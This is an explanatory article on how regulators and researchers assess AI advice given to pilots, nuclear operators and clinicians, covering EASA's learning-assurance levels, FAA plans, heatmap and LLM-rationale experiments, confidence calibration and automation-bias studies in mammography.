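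Congress may again change how federal agencies divide oversight of healthcare AI. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a discussion draft by Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate's health committee, that would specify which AI products fall under FDA and which under ONC. The draft would also let FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis so that better versions reach patients sooner. Hospitals would then have to repeat their local checks more often.

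## Testing AI for pilots, controllers and plant operators

Airline pilots rarely have to run the local checks that hospitals need, because regulators examine cockpit equipment before anyone flies with it. The regulators' method suits software that people write line by line but not machine learning, and regulators in Europe and the United States are now working out what to add.

### How conventional aviation software earns approval

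Engineers first classify a function's potential failure as catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor or without effect on safety. The class determines how much evidence the software needs. Under DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, software must meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic and 26 if its failure would be minor.

Many of the objectives concern traceability. Suppose engineers are building an alert for aircraft likely to run off the end of a runway. One requirement might be that the alert sounds within a second of the predicted stopping distance exceeding the remaining runway. Engineers break this into smaller requirements, and programmers and testers write code and tests for each one. An inspector can then pick any piece of code and find the requirement that justifies it and the test it passed. Engineers also measure which code runs during the tests. If some of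 it never runs, either a test is missing or the code does something no requirement calls for. They also test the software with equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

This paperwork provides evidence of safety that testing alone can't. Regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that with 95% confidence from test hours alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years.

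### Where a trained model breaks the chain

Suppose the engineers train a neural network to find the runway in a camera image because they can state that requirement but can't break it down into rules about pixels. As with an LLM, nobody can read such rules from the network's numbers, so an inspector can't trace any of the numbers to a requirement. The code that runs the network is mostly multiplication and addition, and almost any image exercises nearly all of it. Tests could therefore cover 100% of the code without showing whether the network mistakes a motorway for a runway.

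High accuracy is not enough because, as Military Aerospace explains, engineers also have to establish how a model behaves in conditions that differ from its training data, such as rare weather or an unusual equipment failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed a new discipline, "learning assurance", which would move much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on a sample will perform adequately on operational data outside that sample.

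### EASA's levels

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) sorts AI systems into four levels by their relationship with the human user. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the flight-training industry, gives the sub-levels.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Has no direct interaction with it |
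| 1 | Assists the person (1A), including with decisions (1B) | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Takes some decisions or actions automatically, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with the person | Oversees the system |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Can override it (3A) or cannot (3B) |

Most AI recommendations, as defined at the start, belong to Level 1B, where nothing happens until the pilot or controller acts on the advice. At Level 2, the system may already have acted by the time she notices a mistake, so she has to monitor it continuously instead of judging one proposal at a time.

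Some of the requirements depend on the level, and others depend on how severe a failure would be, as they do for conventional software. EASA also intends to set an initial limit on how critical an AI system's function may be, and to forbid safety-related systems from learning while in service. Developers would instead train a new version on the ground and put it through a controlled change process.

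The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Pilots already depend on a great deal of software that they couldn't explain but an engineer could. Even engineers may be unable to explain a large neural network. EASA conceded in 2021 that it may not always be possible to explain such systems well enough, and that developers may then have to treat the remaining uncertainty as a safety risk and reduce it by other means.

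### A worked example: choosing where to divert

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for an aid that ranks nearby airports when a crew must land early. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that a similar cockpit system, which helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, was a finalist in a competition EASA held in September 2026. The example below is invented, but it follows the questions EASA suggests regulators ask.

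The manufacturer first states the aid's intended function, which is to rank airports and show the ranking to the crew without changing the route. That puts the aid at Level 1B. The manufacturer also states what the aid is not for, such as choosing a field after both engines have failed.

The operational domain comes next, and might cover one aircraft type, a range of weights, certain regions, and weather reports less than an hour old. Outside those limits, the aid should stop ranking airports and show the crew why. The Cockpit Association worries that an AI system might instead give a made-up answer without warning, so the manufacturer has to test how the aid behaves at those limits.

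One practical way to accept a model whose inner workings nobody can inspect is to filter its output with conventional software. In the safety assessment, engineers identify the worst mistakes the aid could make, such as ranking first an airport whose runway is too short for the aircraft or one that is too far away for the remaining fuel. Conventional software can check both, so engineers can use it to remove every such airport after the model has ranked them. They can trace this filter to requirements, as they do with other conventional software. The model can then make only less serious mistakes, such as preferring a distant airport to a closer one with better medical care.

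Data are harder to get because diversions are uncommon, and the records show where crews went but not whether another airport would have been better. The manufacturer would probably simulate thousands of diversions and ask experienced captains to rank the options. The captains will sometimes disagree, as haematologists do when they label bone marrow cells.

The simulated cases must cover the whole operational domain (completeness) and resemble what crews will meet (representativeness). These aims can conflict. Five weight bands, six kinds of weather, four regions, five kinds of emergency, and day or night make 1,200 combinations, so a set of 60,000 cases would average 50 for each. But if the manufacturer drew cases in proportion to how often they occur, a medical emergency at night in heavy snow over a remote region might not appear at all. The manufacturer would therefore need to add cases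 for rare conditions and allow for these additions when calculating overall accuracy.

EASA also wants developers to keep the training, validation and test data independent. If two cases come from the same real flight with only the wind changed, and one is used for training and the other for testing, the test will overstate how well the model performs.

To show with 95% confidence that the aid's first choice is badly wrong in fewer than one case in 1,000, the manufacturer needs about 3,000 test cases with no bad choices. If engineers find a bad choice and retrain the model to fix it, they need new test cases, because they used the old ones to improve the model. They must also repeat the tests on the aircraft's own computer, since compressing the model to fit can make it less accurate.

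Robustness testing checks whether small changes in the input cause large changes in the recommendation. If the reported wind changes from 12 knots to 13, the first-choice airport should not change to one in another country unless the wind has crossed a real limit. Testers would also cut off the weather feed, enter a wrong fuel figure, and leave out a notice that a runway is closed. The conventional filter won't catch the closed runway if it uses the same notices.

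The explanation an aid should give depends on who needs it. EASA asks for one that suits the safety and operational context. A crew with smoke in the cabin might need the spare runway length, the fuel left on arrival and the age of the weather report. An accident investigator needs a record of everything the aid received and displayed, and a developer needs to know which inputs lead to bad rankings.

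Finally, the manufacturer has to show that crews can do their part. EASA suggests asking, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. A strong test would give crews in a simulator some rankings that are deliberately wrong. The manufacturer would measure h0 and h1 directly by counting how often the crews correct bad rankings and how often they spoil good ones. After approval, the airline would watch for worsening performance and for conditions that the tests did not cover.

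### When a person's check replaces approval

Maintenance organisations and design offices are also starting to use AI tools. Under EASA's rule of proportionality, a tool may need no qualification (a formal demonstration that it is fit for its use) if people fully and independently verify its output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. DO-178C already treats conventional development tools similarly.

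The rule is sensible, since there is little point in proving that a tool is reliable if someone will redo its work. But it assumes that the person checking will catch the tool's errors. Suppose a tool looks for cracks in 10,000 images of engine blades, 50 of which show a crack, and it flags 45 of those 50. An inspector who looks only at the flagged images will miss the other five cracks.

If she instead inspects every image herself, without seeing the tool's answers, and misses 10% of cracks, then on average half a crack gets through. This assumes her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. But faint cracks are hard for both to detect, and if she misses 60% of the cracks that the tool missed, three get through. She may miss even more if she sees the tool's answers first.

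Full verification also removes much of the reason for buying the tool. A manager who has paid for it will want to know why the inspector still looks at 10,000 images, and may suggest checking only a sample. Once the inspector does that, the organisation is relying on the tool and should qualify it under EASA's rule, even though the software hasn't changed.

Some outputs are also far easier to verify than others. A pilot can quickly confirm that the runway at the top of a diversion list is long enough, but to confirm that the list leaves out no better airport, she would have to search for one herself. EASA recognises that people can trust a system too much or too little, and warns that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It would be consistent with that warning to ask organisations that want to avoid qualification for evidence of how many errors their checks catch. They could measure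 this by, for instance, inserting known errors into the work.

### How far the European rules have got

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment containing its first proposed AI specifications. The agency wrote them in response to the EU's AI Act, whose requirements for high-risk systems reach aviation through aviation law. The specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they apply to both supervised machine learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled data.

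EASA's proposal leaves several techniques for later: reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), knowledge-based systems (which draw conclusions from stored facts and rules), hybrids of different techniques, and generative AI. It therefore does not yet cover an LLM that discusses a diversion with the crew, although clinics already use LLMs to advise on prescriptions.

A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, ranging from aircraft design to controllers' licences. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

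EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic (knowledge-based) AI and Level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. Issue 02, from March 2024, went only as far as Level 2. The Concept Papers are not law, but according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency was already applying them to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements that a regulator writes for a product with features the ordinary rules do not cover.

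The first approvals have been slow. Dubois (2024), in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, reported that EASA had a framework for certifying a Level 1 system in 2025. In June 2026, CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* still described an AI traffic-detection system only as "potentially certified early in 2026". Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. If he is right, pilots will mostly be vetting recommendations for another decade, and EASA has time to learn from Level 1 before it must approve higher-level systems.

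### The FAA's approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap is a plan and sets no specifications for manufacturers to meet. The FAA intends to work within its existing rules where it can, begin with lower-risk uses, and draw on industry standards. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once training ends, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. Engineers can assess a learned system before each release, but they would have to keep assessing a learning system for as long as it flew.

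The two agencies also describe the human's role differently. EASA's guidance for Level 2 includes "human-AI teaming". The FAA warns against personifying AI and prefers to treat it as a tool, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and use it. For a diversion aid the difference may not matter much, since both agencies would ask about its intended function, limits and evidence. AVweb's *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026) reports that the agencies have agreed to harmonise their approval routes for advanced technologies and to speed up the integration of automated flight-deck systems.

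The FAA has moved faster with AI for air traffic management, which it runs itself. Its predictive system is called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace Routing Trajectories). Daleo (2026) wrote in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September* that the agency would reportedly use it first in airspace above 24,000 feet. The FAA deployed it at three Washington-area airports on 21 September 2026 to predict and reduce flight disruptions, according to *FAA Launches SMART AI Platform in Washington D.C. Airspace* (AirPro News, 2026).

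Three weeks later, Democratic lawmakers called for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review how the FAA had assessed the risks (Johnsson, 2026, *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*). The request doesn't show that SMART is unsafe, but the FAA both operates the tool and regulates its use. By contrast, when a manufacturer submits a diversion aid, a separate body judges it. One FAA office oversees the agency's air traffic services, but the office and those services answer to the same administrator.

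Daleo (2026) reports in *Bedford* that that administrator, Bryan Bedford, has since said the agency is also considering AI for certification projects. If it goes ahead, certifiers would have to vet AI recommendations themselves, and EASA's question about whether anyone fully verifies the output would apply to them.

### What nuclear regulators ask

Nuclear regulators have so far mostly issued principles for AI rather than detailed specifications. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the American, British and Canadian regulators advise developers to match their safeguards to the consequences of a failure and the system's degree of autonomy. They want designers to consider how people will work with the AI, how the rest of the plant will function if it fails, and how the operator will maintain the AI over its life.

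An older practice, testing equipment and operators together, may matter more for control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects applicants to do this when it reviews a new control-room design. Crews work through normal operation and emergencies in a simulator, and evaluators check whether crew and equipment together keep the plant safe. An AI adviser in such a design would face the same test. This comes closer to measuring how well operators vet the AI's advice than any test of the model alone, although running a few crews through a few dozen scenarios reveals little about rare errors.

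Owners of US nuclear plants can make some changes without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's prior approval, but not ones that would more than minimally raise the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions. It is hard to show that a machine-learning model stays within that limit when nobody can trace its errors to a cause.

The evidence needed for a maintenance model depends on how staff use its advice. Suppose a model analyzes vibrations from a cooling pump. If its warnings only lead to extra inspections, a false alarm costs money and a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than before, provided that staff keep to the old schedule. If the plant inspects the pump less often because the model has given no warnings, a missed fault can leave a broken pump in service, so the same model needs much stronger evidence behind it.

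### Who does the vetting

In aviation, certifiers do most of the vetting before pilots see the system. They examine the system's data, training and limits, and the airline trains pilots to use what they approved. Pilots have to know whether a flight is within those limits, but nobody expects them to work out how often the system is wrong. In medicine, that job falls more often to the hospital or the individual clinician, especially when the software is exempt from device regulation because clinicians could, in theory, review the basis of its advice.

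The contrast has exceptions. Regulators review many AI imaging devices before radiologists use them, and a private pilot can consult an uncertified weather app on a tablet. Medicine would also struggle to copy aviation, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and staffing, while thousands of flights a day use the same few aircraft types and can be covered by one thorough approval. Aviation's caution can also leave crews without a useful aid for years while it goes through certification.

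A certifier can require evidence that the diversion aid is reliable across its operational domain, but only the crew can notice on a particular flight that the fuel figure on the screen doesn't match the gauges. If the certifier accepts a weaker model because she expects the crew to catch its errors, and the crew check it less carefully because it is certified, those errors may go unnoticed. Simulator trials with deliberate errors would show her whether crews catch them.

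## What explanations and confidence ratings tell the professional

Certifiers and hospitals can find out how often a system is wrong, but the user has to judge one recommendation at a time. To help, developers add displays such as a coloured patch on an X-ray, a few paragraphs of reasoning or a confidence percentage. FDA's exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review is based on the assumption that such displays let the clinician notice mistakes. Several experiments have tested that assumption by including both correct and incorrect advice.

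### What a system can show

Suppose a model scores the chance of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. To make a heatmap, software calculates how much the score would change if each part of the image changed a little, then colours the most influential parts. The clinician can see which parts influenced the score, but not what the model responded to there. If the heatmap is bright at the bottom of the left lung, the model may have responded to cloudy lung tissue, the edge of the heart, or a wire lying on the patient's chest.

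Models that work from numbers more often come with feature weights, which divide a patient's score among the inputs. If the average patient's risk is 10% and this patient's is 30%, the screen might show that 12 of the extra 20 points came from the white cell count, 6 from age and 2 from the breathing rate. One common method adds each input to many combinations of the others and averages the change in the prediction. Feature weights can help a clinician spot a bad input, such as a child's body weight wrongly entered as 41 kilograms. But they describe how the model calculated the score, not how the disease works. As with the Epic sepsis model, a large weight may only reflect what a doctor already suspected.

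A system can also show similar past cases. It converts each patient's data into a list of numbers and finds the earlier patients whose lists are closest. If the nearest matches to a two-year-old are all adults, the clinician has good reason to think that the child is outside the operational domain. But the model may measure similarity differently from the clinician. For example, it may match two X-rays because they came from the same machine. Many models also don't reach their answers by comparing cases, so the matches do little to explain those answers.

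LLMs can cite evidence for their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes CORA, a dermatology system that searches a library of guidelines, textbook chapters and case reports, and repeats the search if the results look insufficient. It then passes the ten best passages to an LLM, which answers and lists the passages it used. Clinicians can read those passages, but a passage about the right disease may still not support the answer, and they can't see contrary evidence that the search missed.

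An LLM can also write out its reasoning step by step. Each piece of text it produces depends on what came before, so steps written before the answer can influence it and often make it more accurate, while steps written afterward can only justify it. In either case, the text may omit what actually determined the answer. The reasoning is still useful when it includes claims the clinician can check, such as that the child is taking 52 breaths a minute.

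Hospitals that validate a model's accuracy locally may need to validate its explanations too. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that rates surgeons' skill. The researchers grouped surgeons by the size of the prostate glands they were operating on. At one hospital the system's explanations were more reliable for one group, at a second they were equally reliable for both, and at a third they were more reliable for the other group.

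### Heatmaps from a biased model

In a 2023 *JAMA* paper, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heatmaps help clinicians recognise a bad model. The experiment was a vignette study, in which professionals decide written or simulated cases instead of treating real patients. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took the web survey.

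The Hospitalist describes a study in which each clinician reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were present. Clinicians had no AI for the first two patients, AI predictions for the next six, and advice from an imaginary colleague for the last. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

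Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well away from the lungs. The researchers expected anyone who saw such a heatmap to notice the problem.

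Without AI, clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments. The table shows how far accuracy moved from there, in percentage points.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say the heatmaps gave no significant protection. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have.

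The experiment doesn't show why the maps failed. Some clinicians may not have understood what the colours meant, and others may have seen the highlighted bones and assumed the model had detected something they had missed. The participants were younger than average, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Still, the researchers made the fault in these maps as obvious as they could, and faults in a real model would probably be harder to spot.

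Heatmaps add little to accuracy even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they examined, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

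Some experiments with favourable results could not have shown whether explanations lead people to follow wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct. Such an experiment can't distinguish an explanation that helps people judge advice from one that persuades them to follow any advice.

### Written rationales and citations

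Experiments with LLMs have produced more encouraging average results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. A control group worked without an LLM. The other three groups each saw GPT-4 output in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale.

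The radiologists who saw the step-by-step rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis. The researchers concluded that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures barely support this. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw the rationale gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the bare diagnosis did so 30.6% of the time, or 25.0% if the few words of justification were sound.

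Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when the researchers asked it to reason step by step, and in 75% when they didn't. The rationale still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this. But when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the rationale had no significant effect. They point out that this excludes the cases where the format mattered most. The step-by-step format produced only four wrong answers, too few to show much about how well rationales expose errors. The researchers' printed example of a "step-by-step" explanation names the cancer in its first sentence and gives the reasons afterwards.

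The ranked list did worst, although it looks most like ordinary clinical reasoning. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% if it was incorrect. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the groups.

Chanda and colleagues looked more closely at what happens when doctors disagree with the AI, called CORA. Their 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, then chose a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers with CORA's help and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

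Citations helped indicate whether an answer was right. On the 192 questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. But because most answers looked supported, many of the wrong ones did too. The percentages work out to 24 wrong answers, 11 of which had a citation that most of the physicians found supportive.

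When a physician had the right answer and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when a citation seemed to support it (77%) than when none did (34%). The numbers are small, and since physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, those already inclined to agree may have rated them more generously. The experiment also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations.

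*AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on LLM second opinions, cites a finding by Umerenkov and colleagues that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained nontrivial errors. Explanations also take time to read. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step rationales averaged 189 words, three times as long as the diagnoses alone.

### What "80% confident" should mean

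A confidence figure is much quicker to read than an explanation. A model that sorts images into categories usually produces a score for each category, which software converts into numbers that add up to 100%. These numbers look like probabilities, but they may not match how often the model is right until developers adjust them using cases with known answers. An LLM can write "I am 90% sure", but this is generated text like the rest of its answer. Developers can also estimate its confidence by asking it the same question many times and counting how often it gives the same answer, though it may repeat a mistake.

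A confidence rating should be calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 recommendations marked 80% confident are right. Even for a calibrated system, the number could easily fall anywhere from 72 to 88 by chance, so a hospital needs many cases before it concludes that the rating is off. If only 60 are right, the system is overconfident, and a clinician who trusts the rating will question its advice too rarely.

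Good overall calibration, like good overall accuracy, can hide poor results for one group of patients. If 80 of 100 recommendations rated "80%" are right, that might be 47 out of 50 for adults and only 33 out of 50 for infants. Well-calibrated ratings can also be uninformative. A program that is right 80% of the time and rates every recommendation "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the clinician find the bad ones.

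When confidence ratings are calibrated and vary between recommendations, a professional can apply the earlier odds calculation to a single recommendation. If the program is 80% confident, a sign of error makes the advice more likely wrong than right only if that sign is more than four times as common when the program is wrong as when it is right. At 98% confidence, the sign has to be more than 49 times as common. This works only if the program hasn't already taken the sign into account.

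LLMs tend to write fluently whether or not they are right. In interviews for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals worried about errors that the AI states confidently. One surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistakes can usually be detected, sometimes because the doctor sounds unsure, but that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident AI.

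### Hiding the doubtful advice

Developers can instead withhold advice that is likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. Simulations of it usually assume that a clinician who gets no advice decides as she would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients again had respiratory failure, and the AI scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100.

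Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. One group saw all the AI's scores, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong score, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold, so the filter was far better than a real one would be. The table covers only the decisions where the filter would withhold the score.

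| | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without the condition | Untreated with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Score shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Score withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, although they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. They may also have given more weight to the conditions whose scores they could see. Missed treatment rose much less among clinicians who had used decision support before (2 points, against 13 for the others), but these clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with decision support may not be the reason.

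Real systems also have to detect when they are likely to be wrong. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites work by Machcha and colleagues showing that an LLM can be good at diagnosis but not at declining to answer. The paper also distinguishes asking for more information from handing the case to a clinician. For the feverish child, a request for a malaria test would be more useful than "the model defers to you".

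### Does she need to understand the model?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required doctors to understand why a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. Because medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong, London thinks it is a mistake to give up accuracy for an explanation. He argues that regulators should instead limit each system to the specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate and reliable.

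The experiments mostly support London's argument. Explanations added little accuracy, and neither Spitzer's radiologists nor Chanda's physicians did better with the AI than the AI did alone. But lithium tablets don't change from year to year, while a software update can change a model overnight. London's standard is also stricter than it sounds, because many clinical tools have never had the kind of trial that a new drug must pass. And a clinician who knows that a model was 95% accurate in testing still doesn't know which patients it will get wrong.

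In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can follow instead of explaining opaque ones. She says a separate explanation must sometimes misdescribe the model, because one that always matched it would make the original model unnecessary. She argues that using models people can follow doesn't usually reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful measurements. One of her examples is a set of three rules about age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts.

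The Michigan heatmaps support her complaint about explanations added afterwards, but they don't show that clinicians would make better use of a model they could follow. The closest test is *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small study that gave 21 clinicians a tool that underlines sentences in a child's records, labels each with a diagnostic criterion, and suggests a diagnosis by counting the criteria. The counting is easy to follow, but a neural network assigns the labels. When the suggestion was wrong, fully trained clinicians were still right 67% of the time and trainees were never right, though the trainees' figure appears to rest on only four decisions. If that figure holds up, a readable model helps mainly clinicians who know enough to recognize when its suggestion is wrong.

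A readable model may be more valuable to a certifier, who has months to examine it. The diversion aid described earlier applies Rudin's principle to the worst errors by using a conventional filter, in which engineers can trace every rule that removes an unsafe airport.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam took a third position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current explanation methods can help developers find faults in a model but can't assure a clinician that an individual decision is right. A clinician looking at a heatmap has to guess what the highlighted area means, and people tend to guess that the model used the feature they would have used. Like London, they would rely on thorough validation instead.

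Jabbour's first experiment supports them strongly, and so do the 15 correct answers that Chanda's physicians gave up when a citation seemed to back CORA's mistake. But the same physicians resisted almost every wrong answer whose citations didn't seem to support it. Unlike a heatmap, a citation is something a clinician can compare with the recommendation without knowing anything about the model. A clinician can do the same with a breathing rate in a rationale, and a pilot can check the runway length beside an airport's name against a chart. In Chanda's experiment, the check failed when a passage was on the right subject but did not establish the answer. The researchers suggest that designers try marking this difference on the screen, or requiring an explicit check before a physician changes her answer.

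## How often professionals accept wrong advice

The physicians in Chanda's study gave up most of their correct answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake. Other researchers have planted wrong advice specifically to measure how often professionals follow it. Their main figures range from about 7% to about 50%, but much of the difference comes from what they counted.

The method of making automation fail on purpose comes from aviation, where Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it in flight-simulator studies in the 1990s. A simulator lets researchers choose when the failure happens, know what the right response was, and repeat the same failure with every participant without endangering anyone. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, credit Mosier and colleagues with naming automation bias and dividing it into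 omission and commission errors. Researchers test for omission errors by keeping the system silent when it should give a warning, and for commission errors by making it recommend the wrong thing.

### Cancers the software did not mark

The same method suits breast screening because biopsies and later scans show which women had cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides what to do about them. If the software leaves a cancer unmarked, the radiologist may miss it too, which is an omission error.

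Roy and colleagues summarise the early studies of this software. Alberdi and colleagues found that incorrect prompts led readers to miss cancers they had read correctly without help. Povyakalo and colleagues found that the software helped some readers find cancers and hindered others. The share of cancers found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and fell by 14.5 points among the six who were best at it.

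The software probably hurt the best readers most. A mark on a cancer doesn't help a good reader who would have found it anyway, but a missing mark can lead her to miss a cancer she would otherwise have found. A weaker reader would have missed many of those cancers in any case. The average effect across both groups can therefore look harmless even when the best readers do much worse. Across a whole population, Fenton and colleagues found a lower area under the curve with the software (0.871) than without it (0.919).

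Newer AI can have the same effect. In a 2026 study in *Radiology*, ten readers from the British National Health Service's breast-screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 with it six weeks later. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the set included 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer and 14 where it had raised a false alarm. Readers detected a median of 71% of the cancers the AI had missed when they read without it, and 39% when they read with it. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, found that they looked less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer.

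Each reader saw the same mammogram with and without AI, so this design directly measures how much worse readers do when the AI flags nothing. Any memory of the first round should have helped in the second. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal because the study had only ten readers and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors.

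### When the AI suggests the wrong category

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested for commission errors by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

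The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives their accuracy over all 40 mammograms.

| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

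A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. The less experienced groups did worse than this by checking the suggestions, and the very experienced group did about one percentage point better. That group had only five people, so its gain could easily be due to chance.

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggested rating that was too high. Such an error can send a healthy woman for further tests, whereas a rating that is too low can leave a cancer untreated.

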